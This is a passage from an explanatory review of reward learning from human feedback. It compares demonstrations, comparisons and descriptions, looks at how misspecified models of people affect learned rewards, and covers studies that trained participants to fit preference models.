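Results from demonstrations also vary widely. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, 12 people guided a real robot arm carrying a mug. The researchers told them beforehand that the mug should stay upright, close to the table, and away from the laptop and people. The robot had already learned from a fixed set of demonstrations that neglected one of these features. Each person then gave three more demonstrations of each of two tasks in all three conditions.

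| Before the new demonstrations, the robot | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Gave no information | −0.018 |
| Carried out the path it thought best | −0.016 |
| Named the feature it was uncertain about | +0.021 |

Naming the feature led to significantly better rewards than the other conditions did (p < 0.001). The changes are small on a scale where 1 is the full range of reward across the test paths. More surprisingly, the extra demonstrations made the reward slightly worse in the other two conditions.

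The learning algorithm explains much of this difference. Instead of one rationality coefficient for a whole demonstration, it uses one for each feature:

P(path) ∝ exp(β₁ × w₁ × feature₁ + β₂ × w₂ × feature₂ + …)

Here β₁ measures how carefully the person attended to feature 1, and w₁ is its true weight. The demonstrations reveal only the product of the two. Someone who cares a lot about the laptop (w₁ = 3) but barely attends to it (β₁ = 0.1) produces the same paths as someone who hardly cares about it (w₁ = 0.3) but attends to it fully (β₁ = 1).

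When the robot had named the laptop, it was reasonable to assume that people were attending to the laptop. The algorithm therefore used a high β for the laptop and a low β for the other features in the new demonstrations, and the reverse in the old ones. The other conditions gave no basis for these settings.

The researchers then retrained the robot on the named-feature demonstrations without these settings. The reward changed by −0.017, about the same as in the other two conditions. When they used the settings in all three conditions, the conditions no longer differed significantly (p ≥ 0.183). With 12 people, though, the study could have missed a moderate benefit from the demonstrations themselves.

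The explanation changed what people showed. People given the explanation mostly reported emphasising the feature it named, whereas those who had watched the robot's path often misidentified the problem. But a better demonstration was not enough, because the algorithm also needed information about what the person had been paying attention to.

Of the five explanations, implementation has the strongest experimental support within a single feedback type. It may also have affected results across the table of studies. In at least seven of the 13 rows, the method that came out ahead was one the researchers had proposed. They may have tuned their own method more carefully than its rivals, although journals' preference for successful new methods would produce the same pattern.

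### Which outcome do the researchers measure?

In Wilde and colleagues' study, slider feedback predicted people's later answers better than choices did, but the same people were about equally satisfied with the robot's behaviour after both. Two studies comparing these methods could therefore reach different conclusions if one measured prediction and the other measured satisfaction.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* has a similar mismatch. Naming the uncertain feature improved the reward but did not significantly reduce workload, which averaged 25.6 in that condition and 28.1 and 28.3 in the others. Five people preferred having the feature named, five preferred watching the robot's path first, and two preferred no information. Some who liked watching the path said it gave them something concrete to repair.

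Even two measures of the same reward can give different results. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, a simulation study by Metz and colleagues, found that a high correlation with the true reward did not reliably lead to good behaviour. The rewards learned for a four-legged robot correlated well with the true reward, but the robot performed poorly compared with one trained on the true reward. A humanoid performed almost as well as an expert despite lower correlations, particularly when it learned from demonstrations. Robot B in the earlier cup example also took the best path despite a negative correlation.

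We should therefore be careful with CRED's correlations too. A rise from 0.75 to 0.97 means the robot learned a more accurate reward, but it doesn't measure how much better the robot would behave.

### Does any type win when the other differences are gone?

Metz and colleagues' simulations remove many of the differences between the human studies. A program generated 10,000 pieces of each type of feedback, and the researchers trained agents on the resulting rewards in the same way. Six of the ten environments had a simulated body that had to walk, run, hop or swim, one had a robot arm, and three were driving tasks.

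The six types of feedback were ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions, and comparisons between descriptions. A description gave the average reward for a cluster of similar situations and actions, so it was a number rather than a sentence.

The best type of feedback depends partly on the task. The two kinds of description generally did best, but demonstrations did best for the swimmer, and in several environments other types matched or beat ordinary comparisons. Experiments with people might therefore disagree if their tasks differed, even if they were otherwise perfectly matched.

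We can't learn much about language from the strong results for descriptions, because the program calculated every description from the true reward. No person could assign accurate numbers to 10,000 clusters, and the researchers acknowledge that descriptions would be hard to collect from people. Demonstrations and corrections were at a disadvantage because they came from trained agents that may not have been optimal.

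When the researchers added random noise to the feedback, ratings and comparisons lost more of their correlation with the true reward than descriptions did. Moderate noise sometimes improved the final behaviour, particularly with corrections. The researchers suggest that noise mostly changes the labels on nearly equal pairs, so the learner concentrates on pairs with clearer differences.

Combining all six types by averaging their rewards did not work reliably. It matched the best single type for a cheetah-like robot but did no better than the average single type for a two-legged walker.

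### What if the learner has the wrong model of the person?

A learner needs a model of how people turn their preferences into feedback. If the model fits comparisons better than demonstrations, demonstrations will seem to teach less than they would with a better model. The tile study gives some evidence of this in people, because fitting β to each person reduced regret for demonstrations but made no significant difference for comparisons.

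Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how accurate the learner's model of a person has to be when that person gives demonstrations. They first prove that in tasks with continuous actions, such as steering, any set of demonstrations could come from a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but whose reward the learner gets badly wrong. They construct this person by changing the predicted behaviour only at the exact actions in the data. Real people are unlikely to differ from a model in such a contrived way.

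Their second result is more encouraging. It assumes, roughly, that an action which becomes less attractive as a reward weight rises doesn't become more attractive again as the weight rises further. Then

expected squared error in the weights ≤ (2 / c) × average gap between person and model

The gap measures how much the person's probabilities of choosing each action differ from the model's, averaged over the situations the person gets into. The constant c depends on how strongly behaviour responds to the reward. Halving the gap halves the largest error the formula allows. Under this assumption, a slightly wrong model can't make the learned reward badly wrong.

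Hong and colleagues tested how a learner's model of the pilot affects the reward it infers, using lunar lander flights by ten people. The learner had to infer the landing pad's position from the flights. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a learner that assumed they were expert pilots would put the pad in the wrong place. The researchers trained a program to imitate the flights, then gradually changed the learner's model from a near-perfect pilot to this imitation. The estimate of the pad's position improved as the model became more like the people. This is a simple case, because the reward had only one unknown number and the program combined all ten people into a single pilot.

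Large errors in the model can still do a lot of harm. *Human irrationality* (2021) used simulations to compare learners that knew what kind of irrational behaviour to expect with learners that assumed ordinary noisy choices. The wrong assumption did far more damage than the differences between the kinds of irrationality. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small nearby reward because they haven't looked far enough ahead to notice a larger one. A learner that assumes they considered both will conclude that the two rewards are almost equally good.

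#### Training people to fit the model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people fit the model, instead of making the model fit people better as researchers usually do. Their participants compared short clips of a delivery vehicle in a game where each move subtracted 1 point, a coin added 1 and reaching the goal added 50.

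There are two common models of how people make such comparisons. Under one, they prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Under the other, they prefer the clip with lower regret, which here means that its moves lose less reward compared with the best possible play. Suppose the vehicle starts ten moves from the goal, and each clip lasts three moves:

| Clip | Reward during the clip | Best total after finishing the game | Regret |
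|---|---|---|---|
| Moves away and collects two coins | −1 | 36 | 4 |
| Moves towards the goal | −3 | 40 | 0 |

In a made-up example, two clips each last three moves, and only the first includes collecting coins. Someone who adds up the points in each clip prefers the first, and someone who thinks ahead prefers the second. If people think ahead and choose the second, a learner built on the assumption that they add up points will treat their choice as evidence that collecting coins is bad.

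In one experiment, people saw either the total reward or the regret of each clip but weren't told to use it. Each of these groups had about 40 people, as did a control group that saw neither number. Both displays made people's answers fit the corresponding model better (p < 0.01). The rewards learned from those answers also produced near-optimal behaviour more often than the control group's, except that with the largest sets of answers, the total-reward group only matched the control group. As in the tile study, the tests treat individual answers as independent, so the p-values are probably too small.

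People don't always follow the model even when they are shown the reward, though. The volunteers in *Residual Reward Models* also saw each clip's total reward, but for some kinds of pairs they still often chose the clip with the lower total.

In practice, a learner can't show people the true reward or regret, because if it knew them it wouldn't need feedback. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore also trained people to calculate either quantity themselves, with ten people in each group. The training again made answers fit the intended model better, but the learned reward improved only for people trained to use regret. Rewards learned from people trained to add up points led to comparatively poor behaviour, so answers that fit the model more closely don't guarantee a better reward.

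The training did not always carry over to a new game. People who had learned to add up points still did so, but those who had learned to use regret fitted the regret model no better than untrained people. The researchers suspect that learning about regret and then learning a second game was too tiring. Changing only the wording of the question also sometimes helped, but the effect was significant only for some models and settings.

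Two studies could use the same clips and the same algorithm and still get different results because they explained the comparisons differently. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues intend their training of participants to change only how people express their preferences. But they assigned the reward, so they couldn't test whether training also changes the preferences, and the experiments can't show whether it is safe when people teach what they themselves want.
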